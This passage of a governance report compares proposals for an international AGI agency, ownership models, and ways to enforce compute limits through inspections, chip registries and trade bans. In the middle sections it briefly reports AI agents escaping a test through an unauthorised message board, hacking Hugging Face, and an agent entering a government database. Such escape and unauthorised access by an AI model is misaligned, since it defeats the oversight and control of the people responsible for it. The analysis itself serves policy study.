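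The switches also create a danger, because if each leader could use them independently, New Zealand's prime minister could halt a trillion-dollar project or threaten to. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the switches. He offers an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would probably find that easier to accept because its own chips would keep working if an ally left, but for the same reason the arrangement would be a weaker check on American power.

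### Belfield's project under American control

MacAskill gives the allies votes and tries to ensure that those votes can affect decisions. Belfield expects the United States to share less power. In his public-private partnership, the American government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who would probably have no formal votes. The computers would be in the United States, and American security services would guard them. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a warplane that several countries paid for but whose most advanced capabilities went first to the United States.

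Belfield's likely partners overlap with MacAskill's, but he includes Taiwan from the start. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, although the partnership could share some evidence about its training runs to reassure Beijing. He also thinks other governments would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, since the United States could hardly persuade all its partners to prepare one in secret.

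He would not ban private frontier training either. The partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, and would pass them on to licensed companies once it had trained its model. Private developers could keep working on smaller models or build on the partnership's model.

Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one for resistance to misuse depends on allies having some influence. Without votes, allies could complain or leave. A Dutch threat to leave would be serious if the Netherlands also stopped supplying its chipmaking machines, but Japan and South Korea rely on American military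 protection and might not dare to leave.

### A partnership without the United States

Middle powers could also start a coalition without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries with strong research and some computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint, and its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

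They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, the dataset they used listed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. A partnership of those G7 countries would have started with about one-fourteenth of the American total. The EU planned to build five large data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would close part of the gap, though American companies are also building data centres.

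The blueprint's cost estimates are for a single leading project and leave out staff:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computer cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford these sums, even though a serious project would need several training runs and many smaller experiments. But the estimates assume that past growth rates will continue, and they may be much too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, and that another forecaster expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. At those prices, a partnership would have to rely on more efficient methods. The blueprint points to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which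 came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

The case for a small coalition also depends on researchers coming home. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 work in or originally come from countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates the available talent because it includes people who have moved to American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

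The partnership would still depend on American chips. In June 2026, people in Canada and France lost access to Anthropic's best models because of a letter from the US government. A joint European and Canadian model would protect them from losing access that way again, but the US government could still restrict their supply of chips.

Another weakness of the blueprint as a route to a global agency is that it would not limit anyone else's training, so its success would add one more developer to the race. The blueprint responds that a capable partnership could bargain with Washington and Beijing over common rules and attract researchers who care about safety. MacAskill also wants other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, so the blueprint could become the first stage of his plan. Their bargaining position would be stronger if they could credibly build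 their own AI, which Europe could not do with satellites in 1964.

### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

Intelsat mainly had to sell telephone and television links. If a country stayed out and launched its own satellite, Intelsat lost some customers. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small and did little harm. But an exclusive AI developer would fail at its main purpose if a single outsider trained a dangerous model.

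Even Intelsat's commercial exclusivity did not last. The United States persuaded the first members not to authorise competing systems, and in the 1960s it could enforce this because it controlled the available rockets. The 1971 treaty gave Intelsat weaker protection. *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the text published in the United Nations Treaty Series, required members to consult before setting up another international system and to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. The organisation could respond only with recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt, much as military AI is outside WAICO's scope.

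Europe had its own satellite launcher by 1979. President Reagan permitted competition with Intelsat in 1984, and American regulators then stopped steering traffic to it, according to Rein and Frank. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. The founding members of an AI agency would have to expect similar pressure once one of them thought it could do better outside the agency.

China is also a much stronger outsider than the Soviet Union was. The Soviets were behind in communications satellites and had little need for international links, whereas Chinese companies produce more notable AI models than those of any country except the United States. MacAskill proposes inviting China and rewarding it for stopping frontier training even if it doesn't join. That reward looks small, because if every country were in good standing, China would receive about 0.9% of the project's equity, nearly all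 of it because of its population. China could buy more equity by becoming a member, and the United States might not be able to block its membership alone, since keeping out a willing applicant would be a major decision. But China would be closing its own frontier projects to join one in which the United States had a permanent veto.

The promise to renegotiate may also be worth less than it was in 1964. European governments accepted weak terms because they expected to catch up. With AI, the leader may pull further ahead, especially if its models start doing much of the research. MacAskill's draft allows up to five years between AGI and the permanent agreement, and the American government might be more powerful in those years than ever before. Its partners would be asking it to give up control when it needed them least. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on the later voting shares now,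 or by setting an earlier date for the permanent agreement, but the United States might then prefer to proceed alone.

Forethought argues that allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. The United States could build satellites without them, but it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the best chips. This could also make the negotiations slower than Intelsat's, which took two years after the 1962 Act, and an AI project might not have that long.

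### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill calls his plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He describes the choice of founders as unjust to most of the world's population and defends it only as perhaps the most that the United States would accept. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving one project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, so negotiators could change almost everything else.

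MacAskill also thinks American leaders would be much more likely to agree if they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If they saw AI as just another technology like electricity or the internet, sharing the cost would be one of the better arguments for joining, and the threats allies could make would be less believable. He thinks leaders are more likely to see AI this second way.

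Since writing the proposal, he has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be milder than he expected, and that companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, well-regulated private companies might suffice, without the bureaucracy and concentration of power that worry him about a single project.

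## The case against any single global developer

MacAskill still thinks an international project could be worth having. Others reject the idea outright, for very different reasons. The US government opposes global control of AI. Some researchers fear that a single developer would have too much power, whoever owned it. Some campaigners think that nobody, including an international agency, should build superintelligence yet.

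### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France chaired the UN Security Council in September 2026 and arranged its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France thought the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The Council also had an incident from July to discuss, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

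Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Council. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), but his requests were modest. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share those reports. Amodei asked world leaders to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them.

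A standards body with some power to inspect could do all of this. Neither executive offered to hand over models or asked for an agency that could block the training of one. Both also said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. An international agency would be neither a company nor a country, but a project in which the United States had 52% of the votes would come fairly close to belonging to one country.

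### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or creating a "new global governance structure". He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He had told the Council much the same in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the summer's incidents had not changed the American position.

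The administration has given several reasons for it, including growth. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the president told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. In the same speech, Trump said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. In February, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

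The administration also argues that its approach leaves other countries with more sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts global governance with "real AI sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Allies would get American technology and investment, but they would not get a vote on what American companies build.

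Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. The White House did look isolated on safety. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards, and France wanted a global governance mechanism within the UN. But as far as the press reported, no government at the meeting proposed a joint developer. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose oversight within a UN framework, but its ambassador urged countries to promote open-source models, which an exclusive developer would have to forbid.

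Supporters of an agency can point out that the US government accepts centralised control when it holds that control. Three months before the meeting, one letter from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to switch off its best models worldwide. Leaving AI to national governments also doesn't protect every country's sovereignty. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, and Australia does not regulate how OpenAI tests its agents in California. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

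The argument about China is also weaker against some designs, since a coalition under American leadership could preserve the American lead. The argument about growth is harder to answer, because an exclusive developer requires closing other companies' frontier projects, and no president will do that without believing the danger is real. The United States made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that September, which suggests it will cooperate when nobody has to stop building AI.

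### A developer without competitors

When several companies build frontier AI, customers and employees can leave one for another, and outsiders with similar skills can find a company's mistakes. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. An exclusive developer would have no competitors to serve its customers, hire its employees or find its mistakes. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued against merging the Western AI projects into one, largely because whoever controlled the merged project would face fewer checks.

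A single global developer would be worse than an ordinary monopoly because advanced AI could help someone seize power. To do so, a leader normally needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI might replace many of them. Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

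Bostrom also gives what is probably the best reply. A leading developer may need to stop at some critical level of capability while its researchers test new safeguards. If competitors are close behind, stopping may let somebody less careful take the lead, a risk that a lone developer doesn't face.

Competition between American companies also does little to check the American government, which has power over all of them. Votes shared among several governments might be a better check, if the host country respected the votes. So the choice depends a good deal on whether an AI that nobody controls seems more dangerous than one that a few people control completely.

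### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes that companies keep developing AGI under their host country's rules, while people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. He thinks the present industry is already a rough version of this. For example, Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, although a few people hold the controlling stakes.

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several, so his proposal is not really an argument against monopoly. If there were only one, the US government could license only that company, waive antitrust law and keep chips from its rivals, which would make it an exclusive developer too. His main disagreement with supporters of an agency is about ownership.

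He imagines an "AGI Corp" with several classes of shares. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be only for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. Rival powers could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could block a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

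Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares today. The difference is small, and a global agency that gave countries shares by population would spread ownership far more evenly than either. Bostrom accepts that a UN project could be more inclusive, but doubts that today's powerful governments and investors would support it. He also doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

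The model depends heavily on property law. If the US government seized the company, foreign shareholders could sue in American courts for the compensation that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. A treaty partner has less protection, because if Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law. Bostrom concludes that shares may be a more reliable promise than a seat in an international organisation.

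One of his own examples shows the limits of this. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US Army seized the land after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Shareholders in an AGI company might likewise win compensation years later without ever regaining control.

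Foreign investors would also need changes to American policy. A government committee can block foreign stakes in sensitive companies, or limit the investors' votes and access to information. Congress could pass a law against nationalisation, but a later Congress could repeal it. A government can also freeze assets without taking them, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Chinese officials would surely consider that risk before closing their own laboratories in exchange for American shares.

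Bostrom also suggests physical protection. The company could put data centres in several countries, and its American ones could need coded messages from foreign governments to keep running. If two-thirds of those governments stopped sending them, the American data centres would shut down. Washington would probably resist giving foreign governments that power over its most important company as strongly as it would resist MacAskill's version.

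Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the technology. A French pension fund with a stake in Anthropic would still have lost the use of Fable 5 in June. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might restrict sales abroad and that rivals might therefore continue their own projects, but he thinks they would have even more reason to do so if they owned no shares.

Some readers of the paper objected to the windfall for founders and early investors. One had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger, and thought it unfair to reward those who did invest. A host government could tax the largest gains more heavily, but a tax close to 100% would destroy the property rights the model depends on.

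### Prohibition without an exempt developer

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference who owns it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Time* in March 2023, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". Such a moratorium would also rule out a global agency that kept building after everyone else had stopped.

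OpenAI's July incident gives this view some support. The agents escaped during a test, before any release, so an agency that never sold its models could have the same accident. MAGIC, the exclusive developer proposed in 2023, would have no internet connection, which would make that kind of escape much harder. But its researchers would eventually have to decide whether a more capable system was safe, and they might be wrong.

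Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the plan for MAGIC, has supported both a common project and a ban. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with three colleagues, emphasized the ban more than the MAGIC plan had. Under its plan, governments would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A treaty would then create several institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, to develop powerful AI that people could control.

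On the day of the Security Council meeting, Miotti called in *Time* for governments to prohibit superintelligence now. That demand doesn't show whether Miotti still supports a joint laboratory. It fits the first stage of the 2024 plan, but a government could adopt the ban and never build the laboratory.

Other campaigners call for measures that do not need a single global developer. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require companies to get a licence before they develop an AI system and another before they release it. He also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Countries would close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

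A ban still needs some way to end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Scientists would need evidence to reach that consensus, and a joint laboratory could produce some of it. Supporters of an agency can also argue that secret development gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so a trusted laboratory should stay ahead of anyone breaking the ban. But the laboratory's discoveries could leak and make secret development cheaper still.

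Much of this disagreement is about whether the agency may train models above the limit that applies to everyone else. A prohibition could allow a laboratory that studied control methods on weaker models, but it would rule out MAGIC, which is meant to build ever more capable systems.

### Objections that a different route could meet

Much of the American objection is to how the agency would be created. Trump and Kratsios attack international bodies that would have authority over the United States, and an American project that allies joined on American terms would not have that authority. But the objection that an exclusive developer would slow growth applies even to one that a president created by executive order.

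Critics of concentrated power object to the monopoly itself, whether a treaty or an executive order creates it. The route still matters to them because an executive order would make the agency answer to one president, while a treaty could divide control among several governments. They would object much less to a joint developer that let private companies continue their own work, but such an agency could no longer pause without being overtaken.

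Supporters of prohibition think no legal instrument would make it safe to train a superintelligence. They could still accept a global agency that only decided who may build frontier AI, since it could enforce their ban by refusing every application to build superintelligence.

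## How outsiders and rule-breakers could be stopped

An agency's refusal of an application achieves nothing if the developer can go ahead anyway. An exclusive developer has the same weakness, since it is exclusive only if somebody can stop everyone else. Member states would close their own frontier laboratories on the understanding that nobody carried on elsewhere. If one company or government did carry on, the members would have given the lead to a developer less willing to follow the rules.

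Suppose the United States has joined the agency and an American company trains a model in California that the agency forbids. When officials start asking questions, the company moves the work to a country that never joined. That country's government then takes over the project.

### A forbidden model in California

If the agency rests on a voluntary agreement, a company can break its rules without breaking the law. Other signatories can criticise the company, expel it and stop sharing chips with it. A regulator might sue if the company misled the public, but neither the regulator nor the signatories can switch off its computers.

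A treaty binds the US government, so Congress would also need to pass a law that requires a licence for every large training run and sets prison terms for anyone who trains without one. An ordinary prosecutor could then charge the executives of a company that broke the law, and a judge could order its data centre to close. The agency's inspectors could report their findings but could not arrest anyone. If the US government ignored the report, the other members could suspend their own duties under the treaty, but that would lead to more forbidden training.

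An executive order could work fastest, if a statute supports it. But the June 2026 export controls restricted only who could use a model, and a company ordered to stop training one would ask a court to suspend the order.

Stopping a rule-breaker also requires detecting the training run. Besides advance notice of large runs, Belfield wants auditors to receive anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres. In one check he describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work.

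### What inspectors can find

Inspectors have to find undeclared data centres and check that known ones do only what their owners declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of doing this. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The others depend on security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

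States could use whistleblowers and interviews almost immediately. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The equipment could eventually give much stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around it until researchers solve many technical problems. For example, a government might not trust security features in a chip that a rival's company designed.

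Methods for checking declared work are more advanced than methods for finding undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The owner must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This method cannot reveal a data centre the owner has not declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

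*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses human oversight, technical proof and infrastructure monitoring as ways for the two countries to check each other. It concludes that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that researchers still need to test them with governments and companies. A treaty signed now would therefore have to rely mostly on human oversight at first.

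Hidden data centres are the harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably spot a facility that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a facility fits in a fairly small building but needs the cooling equipment of a much larger one. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip facility fits entirely in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier of satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

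Whether this is good enough depends on where the agency sets its compute threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and several, including MacAskill's, use 10²⁷. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden facility would need roughly this long to reach each limit:

| H100 chips in the facility | How easy it is to find | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
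|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless the owner hides it | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 3 weeks | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 8 months | 6 years | Over 600 years |

If the limit on training were 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites would catch most of the sites that matter today, but a facility that they would probably miss could break a limit of 10²⁴ within a month. Even the higher limit would become hard to police. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now will take about 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and a hidden facility with 10,000 chips could then train it in three weeks.

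Inspectors can also trace chips to the companies that own them. The research group Epoch AI has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary use by small companies, but they could include a large secret cluster. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public does. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellites can see comes from a single open study.

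Inspectors need to get into a suspected site quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give a party 24 hours to open one, up to 20 times a year. Each inspection would need consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which both are expected to use under the draft.

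Restrictions on research are even harder to check, because a few people can test an idea on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including some for detecting secret projects. The list leaves out the least promising ideas and ranks the rest only informally, so it is closer to a research agenda than a working inspection system.

### Moving the work abroad

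In the second stage, the company leaves California. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company sends its weights and thirty researchers to the non-party and rents a data centre there. The host government now has the main legal authority over the project, and it hasn't prohibited anything. American police can't enter the building without its permission.

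American law can still apply to Americans abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are, and an AI treaty could do the same. Under the "do-not-assist" rules proposed by MIRI, the institute that published Scher and colleagues' draft, people and companies from member states could not fund, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere. The thirty researchers would risk arrest if they came home. The rules would not cover an engineer the company hired locally after it arrived, unless that engineer travelled to a member state whose law also applied to foreigners. MIRI also proposes funding former AI developers to move into safer research, partly to make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire.

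US export controls can help stop outsiders and rule-breakers without a treaty. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, promptly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could cover Americans who train forbidden models abroad, but not their non-American colleagues.

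A voluntary agreement offers much less leverage. Its signatories could put the country hosting the training run on a public list, as the Financial Action Task Force does, and hope that banks and suppliers became reluctant to deal with it. This might work on a country that needs foreign investment, but it would probably take longer than the training run.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The company also needs chips, and the host country almost certainly can't make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. If these suppliers' home governments work together, they can decide who gets a frontier data centre.

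The most developed plan for using this power is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can monitor it there. Members would similarly sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that his International AI Agency had certified, and a country could regain access by fixing its rules. Belfield would build the system in four phases:

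1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Whoever holds a chip is responsible for it until the next holder takes over, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, they know whom to ask.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One feature would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.
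4. Members stop supplying countries that the agency has not certified.

Another possible feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed digital certificate. If the company took chips with this feature when it moved, the members could let the certificates lapse, and the data centre would become useless unless the company's engineers found a way around the lock.

Belfield expects the threat to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer without a steady supply soon falls behind. The controls would also affect few ordinary buyers, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

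Belfield concedes that denying countries chips gives them a reason to smuggle chips, develop their own, or find ways to train AI with less computation. Excluded countries could also complain, as many do about the nuclear treaty, that a small group had reserved a technology for itself. Belfield replies that chip controls already exist and will remain, and that his agreement would at least offer a way out of them. This argument is strongest for a Gulf state that wants to buy American chips. It is much weaker for China, which would have to open its industry to foreign monitoring in exchange for chips it is trying to learn to make itself.

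The plan would also be hard to enforce against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop the production of new chips, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support and would risk their own defence by enforcing a rule about training runs.

Governments have started to build a different kind of chip alliance. In November 2026, ten countries signed a declaration on keeping sensitive AI technology out of the wrong hands (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories plan to set up working groups, and US officials expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week (박,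 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*).

The declaration includes buyers and suppliers whom Belfield would need, though Taiwan was not among the first ten signatories. Its stated purpose is to stop adversaries from stealing or illegally acquiring the technology. Belfield would also need members to refuse chips to friendly countries with weak safety rules, a much more awkward request. The Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accuses the signatories of forming an exclusive circle and blockading the supply chain. It would presumably say the same of a chip agreement that China had not helped to write.

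### Trade limits on non-parties

Members can refuse to buy from an outsider as well as to sell to it. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-parties too. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could escape these bans by showing that it was following the protocol's rules. Under these bans, staying out became more expensive each time another large market joined. South Korea, which exported many products containing the chemicals, joined in 1992, probably at least partly for this reason.

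An AI treaty could copy most of this. Members could refuse to sell chips to the company's new host country and block AI services from there, as MIRI proposes. This would also protect companies that follow the rules from cheaper competitors that don't.

Trade limits would be much harder to apply to goods made with a forbidden model. The Montreal negotiators also considered banning goods that non-parties had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible. Almost anything a frontier model produces would raise the same problem. For example, a Danish company that buys accounting software can't tell whether a forbidden model wrote the code. Trade limits would also do little against a government that wanted the model for its army and never planned to sell anything.

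Treaties that penalize violations seem to work better. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review compared six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. In the other five fields, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature that showed promise of making treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link.

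This is evidence against relying on an agency that would only inspect laboratories and publish reports. But the results are averages of studies that differ a lot, and because countries choose which treaties to join, it is hard to know what they would have done without them. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that worked very well, had trade penalties. Inspection may still be necessary, because members can't punish violations they haven't discovered.

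Some of the findings support the other routes. Poirier and Hoffman report larger treaty effects when researchers measured them at signature than at ratification or entry into force. This suggests that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, which supporters of voluntary agreements could reasonably cite. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better, which favours starting with a coalition.

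One proposal for AI builds on this evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify whether countries met its standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with every country that lacked one. Each member would therefore help to enforce the rules, and a government that kept buying from the country hosting the runaway company would risk losing its own access to the market.

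### How long chip control would last

Chip controls slow an outsider down for a limited time. Suppose the host country has a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model requires today. If better algorithms reduce the requirement threefold each year, the country will have enough in about two years without acquiring another chip. The delay will be slightly longer if its old chips wear out, and shorter if it smuggles chips in or makes its own.

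Open-weight models, which anyone can download, shorten the time further. An outsider can start with one and improve it, which normally takes far less computation than training a new model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones.

To deal with this, Scher and colleagues' draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. But the draft also allows unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, and one such cluster could reach the limit in about five months.

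So the timing of an agreement matters. If members stopped frontier training only after a closed model had shown a dangerous ability, an open model with a similar ability might follow within months, and a chip registry would be no help in withdrawing it. For chip controls to delay outsiders by years, members would also have to stop developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models. Chinese companies publish the best open models, so members couldn't do this without China's cooperation.

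### When a government takes over

In the last stage, the host government nationalises the project. Prosecutors in California can still charge the Americans who work on it, but foreign courts generally can't try a government for its official acts or order it to close a data centre. The host is not a party to the treaty, so training the model does not breach it.

Members can still refuse to trade with the country, deny its officials visas and cut off aid, unless they have promised otherwise in another agreement. Going further is legally riskier. International law lets a state suspend some of its obligations towards a country that has wronged it, but training a model does not obviously wrong anybody.

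An executive order was weak against the company in California, but it is quite powerful against the host government. A US president can use the emergency powers behind most American sanctions to block that government's property and its dealings with American banks, chip companies and cloud providers. Other governments could impose similar sanctions under a voluntary agreement, but they would not be obliged to, and the host would look for one that refused.

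The UN Security Council can require all UN members to act. It is the only body that could impose a binding rule on a country outside the agreement without that country's consent to the rule, although every UN member accepted this power by joining. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can decide that something threatens international peace, then order economic sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

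The Council usually uses Chapter VII against particular countries or groups, but it has occasionally written rules for all countries. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. It applies even to countries that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India, Israel and Pakistan.

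A similar resolution on AI could have stopped the company's escape in the second stage by requiring the host country to prohibit unlicensed training by private companies, even if it hadn't joined the agency. Enforcement might still have been weak, since the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mainly collects national reports and offers help. The AI resolution would no longer apply once the government took over the project, because the prohibitions in Resolution 1540 cover private groups, not a state's own weapons programme.

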